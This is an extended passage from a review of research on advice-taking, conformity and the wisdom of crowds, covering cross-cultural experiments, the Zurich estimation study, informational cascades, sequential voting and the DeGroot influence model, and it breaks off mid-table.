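| Strong response to competence | 20% | 70% | 8.9 | 9.2 |

Taking more advice regardless of the adviser's competence helps the worse judge in a pair and hurts the better one, so their average error hardly changes (10.9 against 10.6). Both become more accurate only if they respond more strongly to each other's competence. If people in one country take more advice than people in another, their pairs will not necessarily judge better.

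### Denmark, Iran and China

The main evidence on how people respond to competence comes from the baseline experiment in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues, 2015), in which pairs of men settled disagreements about a faint visual target. The 98 men formed 15 pairs in Denmark, 15 in Iran and 19 in China. The researchers found no significant differences between the countries. University College London said in its press release that the bias "appears to be a universal human trait".

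The result counts against a purely local explanation. If the bias came from Scandinavian egalitarianism, for example, it should have been much weaker in Iran and China. But three small groups are not enough evidence to call the bias universal.

A comparison between small groups can easily miss a real difference. People followed a better partner about 10 percentage points more often than a worse one, which is a rough measure of how strongly they respond to competence. Each man probably arbitrated about 50 disagreements, so chance alone would shift his rate of following his partner by some 7 points. Even if all the men in a country were otherwise identical, comparing two countries with 15 pairs each would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in the response only if it was about 10 points or more, roughly the size of the response itself.

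Real people aren't identical. If the men's underlying tendencies also varied by about 12 points, which is a guess but a modest one, the experiment would miss a 20-point difference between countries about one time in five. A difference that large could mean that people in one country ignored competence completely while people in another responded twice as strongly as the average. If the response was 5 points in one country and 15 in the other, the experiment would miss the difference more than two times in three. Mahmoodi and colleagues' γ, the weight they estimated from each arbitrator's choices, also accounts for confidence and may be more precise than these raw rates. Still, finding no significant difference with 15 pairs per country doesn't rule out quite large differences.

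Three countries are also a small sample for a claim about all countries. If the bias were absent from half the world's countries, there would still be a one in eight chance that three picked at random would all show it, and these three were not picked at random.

The sample was entirely male, though this may matter less than it seems, because the women in the testosterone study by Wright and colleagues showed a similar pattern on the day they took the placebo. The narrow task is a bigger worry. Two men judging faint circles have no rank over each other, while in a hospital or a ministry the better judge may be younger or more junior. Societies differ in how much deference people owe to seniority. In their meta-analysis of advice-taking, Bailey and colleagues suggest that future work should examine the adviser's authority and "power distance", meaning how far people accept an unequal distribution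 of power, but a task without ranks can't show the effect of either.

The follow-up experiments covered even fewer cultures. Mahmoodi and colleagues showed running scores only to Iranian pairs and paid only British pairs for correct decisions. It is therefore unknown whether Danish or Chinese pairs would also have ignored a score, or whether Iranian pairs would have kept the bias when it cost them money. The abstract mentions the three countries, the scores and the payments in one sentence, so readers could easily assume that every version ran in every country.

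### Individualism and the weight of advice

Studies of advice have included many more people. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 samples and found no effect of individualism on the weight of advice. Individualism is how far a society expects people to look after themselves and make their own choices. The analysis used each country's published rating on a 0 to 100 scale, on which the United States scores 91, Germany 67 and China 20.

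Earlier theories made conflicting predictions about which cultures take more advice. People in less individualist societies may take more because they value harmony and obey authority, while individualists might resist advice to protect their sense of autonomy. But a study of 31 nations suggested that individualism makes people more trusting, and more trusting people tend to take more advice. Some of these effects could cancel out, so people in two countries could give advice the same weight for different reasons.

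The meta-analysis had little chance of finding a cultural effect in any case. Ninety-five of the 129 samples came from the United States or Germany, and only 15 came from countries rated below 50. The list of samples that Bailey and colleagues published gives these simple averages, in which every sample counts the same:

| Where the judges lived | Individualism rating | Samples | Average weight of advice | Samples that judged only uncertain or subjective matters |
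|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 52 | 40% | 10 |
| Germany | 67 | 43 | 33% | 3 |
| China, South Korea, Turkey, India and Brazil | 18 to 48 | 15 | 38% | 11 |

The two Western countries differ more from each other than either does from the rest. The averages don't rise or fall steadily with the individualism rating, as they should if individualism had a strong effect of its own.

This isn't conclusive because, as the last column shows, people in 11 of the 15 samples from less individualist countries made forecasts or judged matters without a single right answer, such as share prices. People generally move further towards a stranger's advice on such questions than on questions with a definite answer. This would raise the average for those countries and might hide a tendency to take less advice. The other four samples, three in China and one in India, dealt with questions that have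 a definite answer. Their 349 participants counted coins or guessed weights, and gave advice an average weight of 33 per cent. The comparable averages were 40 per cent in the United States and 31 per cent in Germany.

The five Chinese samples alone ranged from 24 to 65 per cent. The highest figure came from one of only two samples in the meta-analysis in which judge and adviser met face to face. Both were Chinese, so the effect of meeting in person cannot be separated from the effect of being in China. Bailey and colleagues included only papers written in English, and they advise caution about any null result in their analysis.

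### The same experiment in France and Japan

Differences between tasks are less of a problem when one team runs the same experiment in two places. *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups* (Jayles, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment run in both France and Japan. Participants estimated quantities they knew very little about, such as astronomical distances or the number of objects in a picture. They then saw either the previous estimate or the average of the previous three, without knowing which, and could revise their own.

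The researchers used the geometric mean and measured revisions in orders of magnitude. Someone who first says 1,000, sees 100,000 and settles on 10,000 has moved halfway, because 10,000 is ten times the first number and a tenth of the second. This is the weight of advice calculated on logarithms. The median shift in France was 34 per cent, and the distribution in Japan was very similar. Many people kept their first answer exactly, a smaller group adopted the others' average exactly, and most of the rest chose something in between. A few moved away from the average or past it.

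When participants answered the same questions, their first estimates were almost identical in the two countries. This makes the comparison cleaner, because people who know less have good reason to follow others more. If the Japanese participants had made worse first estimates, equal weights could have hidden a difference in how readily they listened.

Individuals differed much more than the two countries did. In each session, Jayles and colleagues used the first 24 questions to pick out the quarter of participants who stayed closest to their own estimates and the quarter who moved closest to what they saw. On the last five questions, the people who had stayed close to their own estimates kept their first answer about seven times as often as they adopted the others' average. Those who had followed others kept theirs less than twice as often as they adopted the average. People's habits therefore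 carried over to new questions.

The experiment removed most of the reasons why people in one country might defer more than people in another. Participants saw an anonymous number and had nobody to offend or impress. In most of the sequences, the researchers had also secretly added artificial participants who always gave the right answer, so the number was often much better than an ordinary group's would have been. The results show that people in France and Japan treat an anonymous number in much the same way, but this similarity may not extend to how they treat a colleague's opinion in person.

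### How people in twelve countries prefer to decide

In the broadest recent comparison, *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds*, Grossmann, Rudnev and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,517 adults in 12 countries and 13 languages about how they like to make decisions. The study did not measure how good their decisions were. The sample included two Indigenous communities in the Amazon, the Shiwiar in Ecuador and the Shipibo in Peru, whose members answered in interviews.

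Participants read everyday dilemmas that the researchers had developed with anthropologists who knew the local cultures. In one, a man has to choose between buying an orchard and buying a herd of animals for his family. In another, a farmer has to decide whether to help a neighbour plant a field at the cost of his own harvest. For each dilemma, participants chose between following gut feeling, reasoning alone, taking friends' advice, and posting the question anonymously and following the strangers' most common answer. In the first and largest stage of the study, the answers varied as follows:

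| Preferred way to decide | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Own reasoning | 37% (Tamil and Meitei speakers in India) | 60% (English speakers in South Africa) |
| Gut feeling | 23% (China) | 40% (Canada) |
| Friends' advice | 9% (South Africa) | 22% (Tamil and Meitei speakers in India) |
| Advice from strangers | 2% (Slovakia) | 12% (Germany) |

Self-reliance, meaning gut feeling or one's own reasoning, was the most common preference everywhere, ranging from 69 per cent in China to 87 per cent in Slovakia. It was 72 per cent in the two Indigenous communities.

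Culture still made some difference. More people preferred advice in places where people tended to describe themselves through their relationships, which psychologists call interdependence. The odds of preferring advice were about 2.6 times as high for each additional point on the interdependence scale, and about a fifth as high for each additional point on a separate independence scale. These estimates are fragile because the model used six characteristics of each place to explain differences between only 16 places. But Grossmann and colleagues found weaker versions of both tendencies when they compared individuals.

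Where people lived accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation in preferences, compared with 20 per cent for differences between individuals and 8 per cent for differences between dilemmas. People preferred advice more often when a character was choosing between two attractive options (24 per cent of the time) than when the character had to weigh self-interest against helping someone (8.5 per cent). That difference is almost as large as the one between China and Slovakia.

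People also saw others as less self-reliant than themselves. They expected people from their own culture to ask friends about as often as to decide alone, and in several places, including South Korea, Ecuador and South Africa, they thought asking friends was the most common approach. Of those who expected others to seek advice, 70 per cent still preferred to rely on themselves. China was the clearest exception, at 42 per cent.

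The results don't show how people weight opinions. The dilemmas had no right answer and the advisers had no track record, so the study couldn't measure accuracy or how people respond to competence. The options in the first two stages were also extreme, because choosing friends' advice meant following it even against one's own reasoning, which gives it a weight of 1. Someone who usually moves 39 per cent of the way towards advice, the average in the meta-analysis, could honestly choose "own reasoning" every time. In a third stage with six samples, Grossmann and colleagues dropped the wording that made the options exclusive, and 72 per cent of choices were still self-reliant.

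Grossmann and colleagues acknowledge that their samples did not represent whole nations and that people may decide differently in real life. They also point out that someone who prefers to decide alone may still copy people they trust or do what most people do.

### Yielding to a majority

The standard test of yielding to a group is an experiment the psychologist Solomon Asch ran in the 1950s. A participant sat among several people who were secretly working for the experimenter, and everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. On some rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. Asch's American students went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time, although people who do the task alone almost never get it wrong.

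Rod Bond and Peter Smith pooled 133 studies of this kind from 17 countries in a 1996 meta-analysis. People in collectivist countries, where the group's wishes tend to come before the individual's, yielded more than people in individualist ones. This was true with each of the three international surveys they used to rate the countries. They also found that yielding had declined in the United States since the 1950s.

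This seems to contradict the meta-analysis of advice, but the two tasks put people under different kinds of pressure. A person guessing the distance between two cities doesn't know the answer and can learn from an adviser. In Asch's experiment, participants can see which line is right, and going along with the others mainly avoids the discomfort of standing out in public. Culture may affect the wish to fit in more than it affects how people use information. That would be consistent with the similar results in France and Japan, where participants answered privately.

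The advice studies may also have drawn on too narrow a range of countries to detect the effect Bond and Smith found. Those that name a single country cover only 11 countries and come mostly from two, while Bond and Smith's studies came from more. Only a study that gives both tasks to the same people in many countries could settle this.

Because yielding fell so much in the United States within a few decades, a country's figure from 1960 may not describe the people who live there now. Some of what looks like a fixed difference between countries may be a difference in when they were studied.

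In a 2015 experiment on copying, Alex Mesoudi and colleagues found another sign of change. Participants designed a virtual artefact and could either improve it by trial and error or copy someone else's. People in mainland China copied more than people in Britain. People in Hong Kong and Chinese immigrants in Britain were closer to the British, so Chinese ancestry alone can't explain the copying. Mesoudi and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure to Western culture, but immigrants may also differ from the people who stay behind in other ways, such as education or willingness to take risks.

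The experiment is closer to the studies of advice, because copying one person's design is not the same as giving in to a majority. When task conditions changed more, the mainland Chinese participants changed their behaviour less than the others did, even though rapid change makes copied designs go out of date sooner. That hints at a cultural difference in how far people adjust their use of others' knowledge to its value, a kind of difference that the baseline pair experiment was too small to detect.

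### What a decisive test would need

To test whether the pattern holds across cultures, researchers would have to measure how people respond to competence, how much weight they give advice overall and how much they yield to a majority, using the same people for all three measures in many countries. Existing studies each cover only one of these, with different tasks and participants, so a country may look responsive to competence in one study and conformist in another only because the studies tested different people.

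*Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk* is a useful precedent, although it concerns financial choices. Its researchers tested people in China, Iran and the United Kingdom on two variants of a task, with a new sample for each variant in every country. A difference that appears in both variants is unlikely to come from chance in one sample or from one odd feature of the task. A study of equality bias could use the faint-target task and a numerical estimation task, such as the number-line task that Sella and colleagues used.

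The samples would have to be much larger than the baseline experiment's 15 to 19 pairs per country. With the same assumptions as before about how much people vary, researchers would need about 65 pairs per country to show that two countries that respond equally to competence differ by less than 10 percentage points, and about 240 to detect a real difference of 5 points. They should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as none, because otherwise a failure to find a difference will again look like proof that the countries are the same.

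To link equality bias to individualism, researchers have to correlate each country's level of bias with its individualism score, so recruiting more participants in each country doesn't add data points. With three countries, the correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be statistically significant. With 16, it has to exceed 0.50, which is still high but achievable if culture has a strong effect.

A comparison across cultures would have to keep the skill gap between partners the same in every country, since the ideal weights depend on it. Mahmoodi and colleagues showed how to do this by secretly making the task harder for one member of each pair. Confidence ratings are harder to equalise because people in different countries may use the same scale differently, and an arbitrator has to know what a partner means by "3 out of 5". Researchers could have people bet small sums on their answers instead,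 or could first check that the ratings track accuracy equally well in each country.

Some pairs should include a man and a woman, and some should include a senior and a junior member, with the junior member as the better judge in half of them. The senior-junior pairs would show whether deference to rank adds to equality bias or replaces it. It would also help to tell some participants in every country that their partner is a computer, because differences between countries that come from politeness should shrink when there is no one to be polite to.

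With 65 pairs for each of two tasks in 16 countries, the basic design would need 2,080 pairs, or 4,160 people. Grossmann and colleagues recruited 3,517 people for their survey, so this is feasible, although a 256-trial session is much more demanding than a questionnaire.

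## What happens to a crowd that sees its own estimates?

When people see each other's estimates, they move closer together, and most of them end up nearer the truth. The group's average usually changes much less, and it may become more or less accurate. The main danger is that someone will treat the agreement as evidence, because it looks the same as agreement among people who answered separately. The risk grows when people answer one after another without first settling on an answer of their own, and a few early mistakes can then decide the verdict of a large group.

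### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz and colleagues published the best-known experiment on this in 2011. They recruited 144 students at ETH Zurich for twelve sessions of twelve people. Participants sat at computers in separate cubicles and could not talk to each other. They answered six questions about Switzerland, covering its population density, the length of its border with Italy, the number of new immigrants to Zurich in 2006, and the murders, rapes and assaults registered that year. The researchers wanted questions that people could guess at but would rarely know the answers to. Participants came within 10 per cent of the truth on every attempt in only 13 of the 864 runs.

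Each student gave five estimates in a row for each question. What they saw between estimates depended on the condition:

- With no information, they saw only their own previous estimate.
- With the group average, they also saw the arithmetic mean of all twelve estimates from the previous round.
- With full information, they saw a list of everyone's latest estimates and a chart tracing how each person's had changed.

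Every session put two questions in each condition, so 24 groups answered under each.

An estimate within 10 per cent of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, one within 20 per cent earned 0.70 and one within 40 per cent earned 0.35. All five estimates counted towards payment, and nobody learned the right answer or their earnings until after the fifth. Students earned nothing extra for agreeing with the others or beating them. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after their first and last estimates, but the others never saw these ratings. The design left out argument, leaders and prestige, so any influence came from the estimates alone.

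### Less diversity, about the same error

In both conditions where people saw others' estimates, the diversity of estimates fell sharply over the five rounds, but collective error did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues call this the social influence effect. In the control condition, neither measure changed much.

If the three people who guessed 70, 90 and 110 when the truth was 100 keep moving halfway to the average each round, their guesses converge on 90.

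| | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 70, 90, 110 | 80, 90, 100 | 85, 90, 95 | 90, 90, 90 |
| Average individual squared error | 366.7 | 166.7 | 116.7 | 100 |
| Diversity | 266.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Collective error | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Nobody finishes further from the truth than they began. The person who started at 70 improves most, with an error that falls from 30 to 10. The person who started at 110 is exactly right after one round, then moves past the truth and finishes 10 away, as at the start. On the Zurich pay scale, the three would together earn 3.15 francs for their first estimates and 4.20 for their last, although their average has not changed.

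Real people move less than halfway towards the group's mean, and they move less each time. Vande Kerckhove, Martin and colleagues (2015) ran an online experiment with 861 people, reported in *Modelling influence and opinion evolution in online collective behaviour*. Participants judged colour proportions or counted objects in a picture, and could revise their answers twice after seeing other people's. In the counting task, the typical person moved 34 per cent of the way to the group's mean the first time and 18 per cent the second. If everybody moved by those amounts, the spread of the estimates would fall to 54 per cent of its starting value (0.66 × 0.82). Diversity is a mean of squares, so it would fall to 29 per cent of its starting value, and the first revision alone would remove more than half of the original diversity.

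Some influence may start before people see each other's estimates. In the Zurich experiment, first estimates were more diverse in the control condition than in the other two, mainly on the crime questions. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people who expected others to see their estimates avoided sticking out.

### The truth moves towards the edge

To measure how central the truth was within a group's estimates, Lorenz and colleagues in effect counted the estimates on each side of the truth and took the smaller number. In a group of twelve, the score ranges from 6, when the truth lies between the two middle estimates, to 0, when it lies outside the range of estimates. Groups that saw others' estimates scored about one point lower than the control groups, and the drop was larger when they saw only the average than when they saw every estimate. The researchers call this the range reduction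 effect.

It mostly results from the loss of diversity. If the average stays the same while the estimates move closer to it, a truth that was some distance from the average must end up nearer the edge of the estimates. In the table above, the truth lies inside the range at the start, at its upper end after one round and outside it after two. Suppose twelve estimates follow a bell curve and the truth is half a standard deviation (a measure of spread) above their average. About four of them will be above the truth. If everyone then moves halfway to the average, the truth is a full standard deviation above it, and only about two estimates remain above the truth.

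The range reduction effect still matters because many people who consult experts look at how far the experts disagree, not only at their average. Someone who uses only the average loses nothing when the range shrinks. But a minister who hears cost estimates of 85, 90 and 95 million may budget 95 million as the worst case. If the real cost is 100 million, the minister would have been safer with the original estimates of 70, 90 and 110 million.

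### Confidence rises

People who saw others' estimates gained significantly more confidence between their first and last answers than people in the control condition. Lorenz and colleagues treat this as a psychological trap, because the groups became more certain without becoming collectively more accurate.

Part of the added confidence was reasonable. In the example, the three people's typical error falls from 19 to 10, so each has good reason to trust their own estimate more. But they would be wrong to treat their agreement as new evidence that the answer is close to 90. After two rounds their estimates differ by at most 10, and they moved closer only because the three people copied each other.

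### Did the crowd get worse?

In the Zurich study, collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially where people saw the group average, and some of the significance tests support the fall. This was despite the paper's title, which states that social influence can undermine the wisdom of the crowd. Later accounts sometimes get the result wrong. Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer (2012), in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds*, write that the groups' deviation from the truth increased, even though Schweitzer also co-wrote the Zurich paper.

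The small improvement arose partly because Lorenz and colleagues judged the groups by the geometric mean but showed people the more familiar arithmetic mean. The estimates were so skewed that moving towards the arithmetic mean raised the typical guess. This helped, at least at first, with the length of the border with Italy, where the first guesses had a median of 300 km and an arithmetic mean of 1,959 km, and the true figure was 734 km. It probably made estimates of the number of new immigrants to Zurich worse, because the median first guess of 10,000 was almost exactly right and the arithmetic mean was 26,773.

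If three people estimate 50, 100 and 800, their arithmetic mean is 317 and their geometric mean is 159. If everyone then moves halfway to 317, the estimates become 183, 208 and 558. The arithmetic mean is still 317, but the geometric mean rises to 277, because the lowest estimate has more than tripled while the highest has dropped by only 30 per cent. The geometric mean is now much closer to the true value if that is 250, but far from it if it is 150, which the geometric mean nearly matched before.

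Mavrodiev and colleagues built this into a model of the Zurich experiment, in which simulated people are drawn towards both the current average and their own first estimate. They conclude that the question of whether social influence is good or bad for a crowd is ill-defined, because the answer depends on the crowd's starting estimates.

The strongest challenge came from Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*. Farrell analysed the Zurich data and pointed out that individuals' estimates improved when they saw other people's, which would also have raised their earnings and given them some reason to be more confident. Rauhut (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered for the four researchers who ran the experiment. They accepted the improvement and said they would have expected it, since by the diversity prediction theorem individual error must fall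 when diversity falls and collective error stays the same. But they noted that the students rated their confidence before learning what they had earned, so higher earnings could not have caused the higher ratings. They worried that an outside decision-maker would see high confidence and some remaining disagreement, and assume that the truth must lie between the estimates. They called this "collective tunnel vision".

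Farrell's objection and the reply are both right, and together they narrow the original claim. If the wisdom of the crowd means the advantage of the average over a typical member, that advantage equals the group's diversity and shrinks whenever members learn from each other. This need not be a loss, because a group in which everyone already knew as much as the whole would have no such advantage either. The harm is that the range of estimates stops being a useful sign of how uncertain the group should be.

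Farrell's point also holds beyond the Zurich experiment. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, reanalysed six experiments, including the Zurich one. These comprised 2,236 trials, in each of which a group answered one question. Diversity fell in 90 per cent of the trials and rose in 9 per cent. Where it fell, it fell by about 64 per cent on average, close to what the figures from Vande Kerckhove and colleagues imply.

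Pilgrim and Becker subtract the theorem's equation before discussion from the same equation afterwards, which gives:

change in average individual error = change in collective error + change in diversity

Individuals therefore get worse on average only if collective error rises by more than diversity falls. In the example, if the three people agreed on one figure, it would have to be below 81 or above 119 for their average squared error to exceed its starting value. In the experiments, people who changed their estimates after seeing others' numbers were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when their group's average had got worse. This was also true of the most accurate quarter of participants. Pilgrim and Becker identified this quarter from answers to other questions, so a lucky first guess could not put someone in it.

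### Answering in turn

In Zurich, everyone gave their own estimate before seeing anyone else's. In meetings, elections and online reviews, people often see what others have said before they answer. Two economics papers from 1992 explained how this can mislead a group even when everyone in it is sensible. One was by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, who called the result an informational cascade.

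Suppose people have to choose between A and B, which start out equally likely to be right. Each person has a private clue that is right 70 per cent of the time. They answer in turn and can see the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own clue. The right answer is B.

| Person | Own clue | Earlier choices | Clues the person can infer, including their own | Choice |
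|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | one for A | A |
| 2 | A | A | two for A | A |
| 3 | B | A, A | two for A, one for B | A |
| 4 | B | A, A, A | two for A, one for B | A |
| 5 | B | A, A, A, A | two for A, one for B | A |

The third person reasonably goes against their own clue. The fourth knows that the third would have said A whatever their clue was, so the fourth learns nothing from the third's choice. Everyone after that is in the same position as the third person. If the five had voted separately, they would have chosen B by three votes to two. Instead they all say A, and anyone who joined later would too.

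The first two clues are both right 49 per cent of the time and both wrong 9 per cent of the time. Otherwise they cancel out, and the next two people start afresh. The probability of a wrong cascade is therefore 9/(49 + 9), or about 15.5 per cent, however many people follow. A hundred people voting separately would almost never produce a wrong majority, so in the queue nearly all the evidence its members hold is wasted. The queue is about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent people.

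Each person gains from looking at the earlier choices, though. Someone choosing alone is right 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 84.5 per cent for someone far down the queue. A cascade, like the convergence in Zurich, can therefore make people better judges individually but less useful as a crowd.

Cascades are also easy to break, because they rest on little evidence. If the fourth person showed everyone their clue for B, the known evidence would be two clues for A and one for B. The next person with a clue for B would then have two clues for each side and would say B. People who state estimates on a fine scale, or say how sure they are, reveal more of what they know than people who only pick A or B.

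### Sequential votes in experiments

In *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), Frey and van de Rijt compared how people voted when they could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer and when they could not. Groups in eight laboratory sessions answered thirty two-option questions on shapes, art, equations, history and geometry. The groups had 10 to 14 members, according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), an article from van de Rijt's university, the European University Institute.

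On the 25 questions that most people got right on their own, the majority was correct in 179 of 200 cases when people answered separately and in 160 of 200 when they could see earlier votes. The majority did better with separate answers in seven of the eight sessions and equally well in the eighth. If seeing votes made no difference, all seven would favour the same condition only about once in 64 experiments. As in the cascade model, individual votes were more accurate when people could see earlier votes, even though majorities were less accurate.

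The other five questions were ones that most people got wrong by themselves. For these, the results partly reversed:

| Questions and groups | Correct majorities, separate answers | Correct majorities, earlier votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Easier questions, laboratory | 90% | 80% |
| Harder questions, laboratory | 35% | 58% |
| Harder questions, online groups of 15 | 38% | 37% |
| Harder questions, online groups of 100 | 9% | 30% |

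The laboratory result on harder questions could be due to chance (p = 0.075), but the result for groups of 100 probably isn't (p = 0.002). A group whose members vote in turn depends heavily on the first few votes, so it behaves like a much smaller group. This makes it less accurate when most people's evidence points the right way, but more accurate when it points the wrong way, because small groups are then more often right by luck than large ones.

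Individuals in the laboratory also did better on the harder questions when they could see earlier votes (57 per cent correct, against 41 per cent when they couldn't), so luck isn't the whole explanation. The model Frey and van de Rijt used had predicted the opposite. They suggest that a few early votes for the right answer led later voters to look at the question differently.

Across all thirty laboratory questions, the majority was right in 193 of 240 cases when people answered separately and in 183 when votes were visible, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The gap depends on the mix of questions, which the researchers had weighted towards those that most people get right. A committee that often faces misleading questions might lose no accuracy by voting in turn.

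In the online groups of 100, later voters eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but on difficult ones a wrong majority persisted, with no sign of correction after a hundred votes. This fits the model, in which each voter's chance of being right depends on how hard the question is and on the share of earlier voters who got it right. When influence is strong and 40 per cent of people would get a question wrong alone, voting can settle with nearly everyone right or with only 19 per cent right, depending largely on the early votes. If only 20 per cent would get it wrong alone, the bad outcome isn't stable and the group recovers from a poor start.

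Voters also trusted a long record more than a short one. Among the first fifty voters, a typical voter's odds of choosing correctly were about 11 times as high after a record of unanimously right answers as after a record of unanimously wrong ones. Among the second fifty, they were about 42 times as high. By then, many of the votes were partly copies of earlier ones, so a longer record deserved less extra trust than it would have if all the votes had been independent.

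Voting in turn can improve a group's verdicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared mock juries whose members voted one after another with juries whose members voted at the same time. The sequential juries reached the right verdict more often. Jurors who voted at the same time acquitted too many guilty defendants, and voting in turn offset this bias by making jurors more willing to convict, though it also led to a very small number of wrongful convictions.

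Studies disagree about whether paying people for their own accuracy makes them follow others more. In Frey and van de Rijt's online experiment, people who received only individual rewards followed earlier votes less than people on a mixed scheme. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* found that individual pay made people converge and made the crowd less accurate, while pay for the group's accuracy kept estimates more diverse.

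### Groups that start with the same bias

A cascade can mislead people who have no bias, but many groups are biased from the start. In *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) put 600 people into online groups of four to estimate the temperature of a room over 25 rounds. Before every estimate, each person saw a thermometer reading that was always correct, but the researchers had told them it might be wrong. The scale ran from 50 to 250 without a unit, so many readings were implausible for a room. From the second round, participants also saw each other's previous estimates.

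Before people saw anyone else's answer, their estimates were too low by 14 to 18 degrees on average, depending on the condition. In the last six rounds they were still about 9 to 12 degrees too low, although the right answer had been on their screens throughout. Once they could see the others' estimates, they moved towards those much more than towards the thermometer.

A group's shared starting bias, meaning how far its average first estimate was from the truth, predicted members' later errors more strongly than their own starting bias did (coefficients of 0.59 and 0.16). This fits the idea that talking to people with the same bias confirms it. But people underestimated hot rooms most, and each group's room stayed at the same temperature for all 25 rounds, so a hot room could have produced both a large starting bias and large later errors without any influence between members. When a person's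 own first answer was left out of the group's average, the other three members' bias still predicted that person's later error, but not reliably better than the person's own bias did.

The experiment provides firmer evidence on a related question, because Salahshour and colleagues randomly varied how estimates reached the other members. Some groups saw the estimates accurately. In others, the computer added an error of up to 5 degrees in either direction to each estimate, set separately for each viewer or the same for all viewers. The researchers counted the rounds in which a group agreed on a wrong value, meaning that its estimates were on average within 5 degrees of the group's mean and that mean was at least 5 degrees from the truth.

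| What members saw | Share of rounds spent agreeing on a wrong value |
|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | 16% |
| A separate distortion for each viewer | 10% |
| The same distortion for all viewers | 22% |

The difference between the two kinds of distortion is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.016), but the difference between shared distortion and accurate estimates could be due to chance (p = 0.28). In all three conditions, about half the groups agreed on a wrong value at least once. Groups with shared distortions stayed at the wrong value longer.

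In both noisy conditions, people closed about half the gap between their own estimate and the others' in each round, so they did not trust their partners more when the distortion was shared. The conditions differed in how many separate errors the group received. When each of four people sees three estimates with separate distortions, twelve independent errors enter the group in each round and largely cancel. When the computer distorts each estimate once, only four errors enter, and three people see each of them. The average of four independent errors has three times the variance of the average of twelve, so shared distortion pushes the group's estimate further in one direction.

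The experiment had no condition in which people worked alone, so it can't show whether seeing other people's estimates did more harm than good overall. Salahshour and colleagues also gave the task to AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT models. These agents became less confident when the estimates they saw were noisy, but they did not start with people's bias towards low temperatures, and shared distortions did not mislead them the way they misled people.

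## When does social influence make a crowd more accurate?

Seeing each other's estimates improves a crowd's average when the people furthest from the truth move the most. If everyone moves the same share of the way toward the average, the average doesn't change, and if the more accurate people move more, it gets worse. In the best-known experiment, the less accurate people moved more, and the average's error fell by about a tenth. A larger later experiment found no such gain. The result also depends on whether one person dominates and on how lopsided the first estimates are.

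### The DeGroot model

Most research on the question uses a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of their own current estimate and the ones they can see. Each person's weights add up to 1 and stay the same from round to round. Some weights can be zero, so the model covers people who ignore everybody or copy a single friend. Under fairly mild conditions, the group ends up agreeing on one number, which is a weighted average of the first estimates. A person's influence is the weight of their first estimate in that average. It is larger if more people see their estimates, if those people give them more weight, and if those people are influential themselves.

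Suppose everyone sees the whole group's estimates and moves the same fraction, s, of the way to their mean, c. Someone who starts at x ends at x + s(c − x). The distances c − x average to zero across the group, so the mean doesn't change, whatever s is. The same holds if people see only a few others' estimates, as long as the same number of people see each estimate and everyone moves by the same fraction. Equal weighting alone therefore can't make a crowd's average more or less accurate.

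The mean does shift if people move different fractions of the way towards it. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 110, so their mean is 90. If only the person at 70 moves halfway to the mean, the estimates become 80, 90 and 110, and the mean rises to 93.3. This new mean gives 22 per cent of the weight to the original guess of 70 and 39 per cent to each of the others, so the two who stayed put gained influence without persuading anybody. If the first person keeps moving halfway to the mean every round, both their estimate and the mean approach 100. If only the person at 110 moves halfway instead, the mean falls to 86.7, further from the truth.

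Pilgrim and Becker use this model to work out when influence makes the mean more accurate. They compare how much influence goes to people close to the truth (calibration) with how much goes to people close to the crowd's average (herding). The crowd's error rises when herding outweighs calibration, once both are on a common scale. Influence held by people near the average does not improve the mean. If the person at 90 holds firm and the other two move equally toward 90, for example, the mean stays at 90.

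Calibration can also go too far. Suppose the truth is 100 and four people guess 80, 90, 106 and 120. The most accurate of them misses by 6, but their mean, 99, misses by only 1. This crowd would do worse by adopting its best member's estimate than by weighting everyone equally. Pilgrim and Becker could not test this part of their theory on their six datasets, because the data don't show how much influence each person had.

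### Networks of forty

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested the model on 1,360 people recruited online. In each of 13 trials, two networks of 40 people answered the same questions. In the decentralised network, everyone exchanged estimates with four others. The centralised network was a star, in which one randomly chosen person exchanged estimates with the other 39, who saw only that person's estimates. Another 320 people, in eight control groups of 40, answered the same questions without seeing anyone else's estimates.

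Everyone gave three estimates for each question. Before the second and third, people in the networks saw the average of their contacts' latest estimates. They did not know the shape of their network, and the screen looked the same in both kinds of network. Six trials used counting questions, such as the number of sweets in a jar or calories in a meal, which tend to produce a few very high guesses. The other seven used percentages, such as the share of people in a photograph who were wearing hats. Some groups instead estimated the share who were not wearing hats, so that the guesses would not all err in the same direction. The researchers paid people for accuracy.

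The model gives very different predictions for the two networks. If everyone in the star moves halfway to what they see, the central person's first estimate makes up half of the group's mean from the first revision onwards. The other 39 first estimates make up the rest, at 1.3 per cent each. If all 40 first estimates were independent and equally good, the effective crowd size would fall from 40 to about 3.9.

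| Condition | Error of the group's mean | Error of the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | down 10% | down 12% |
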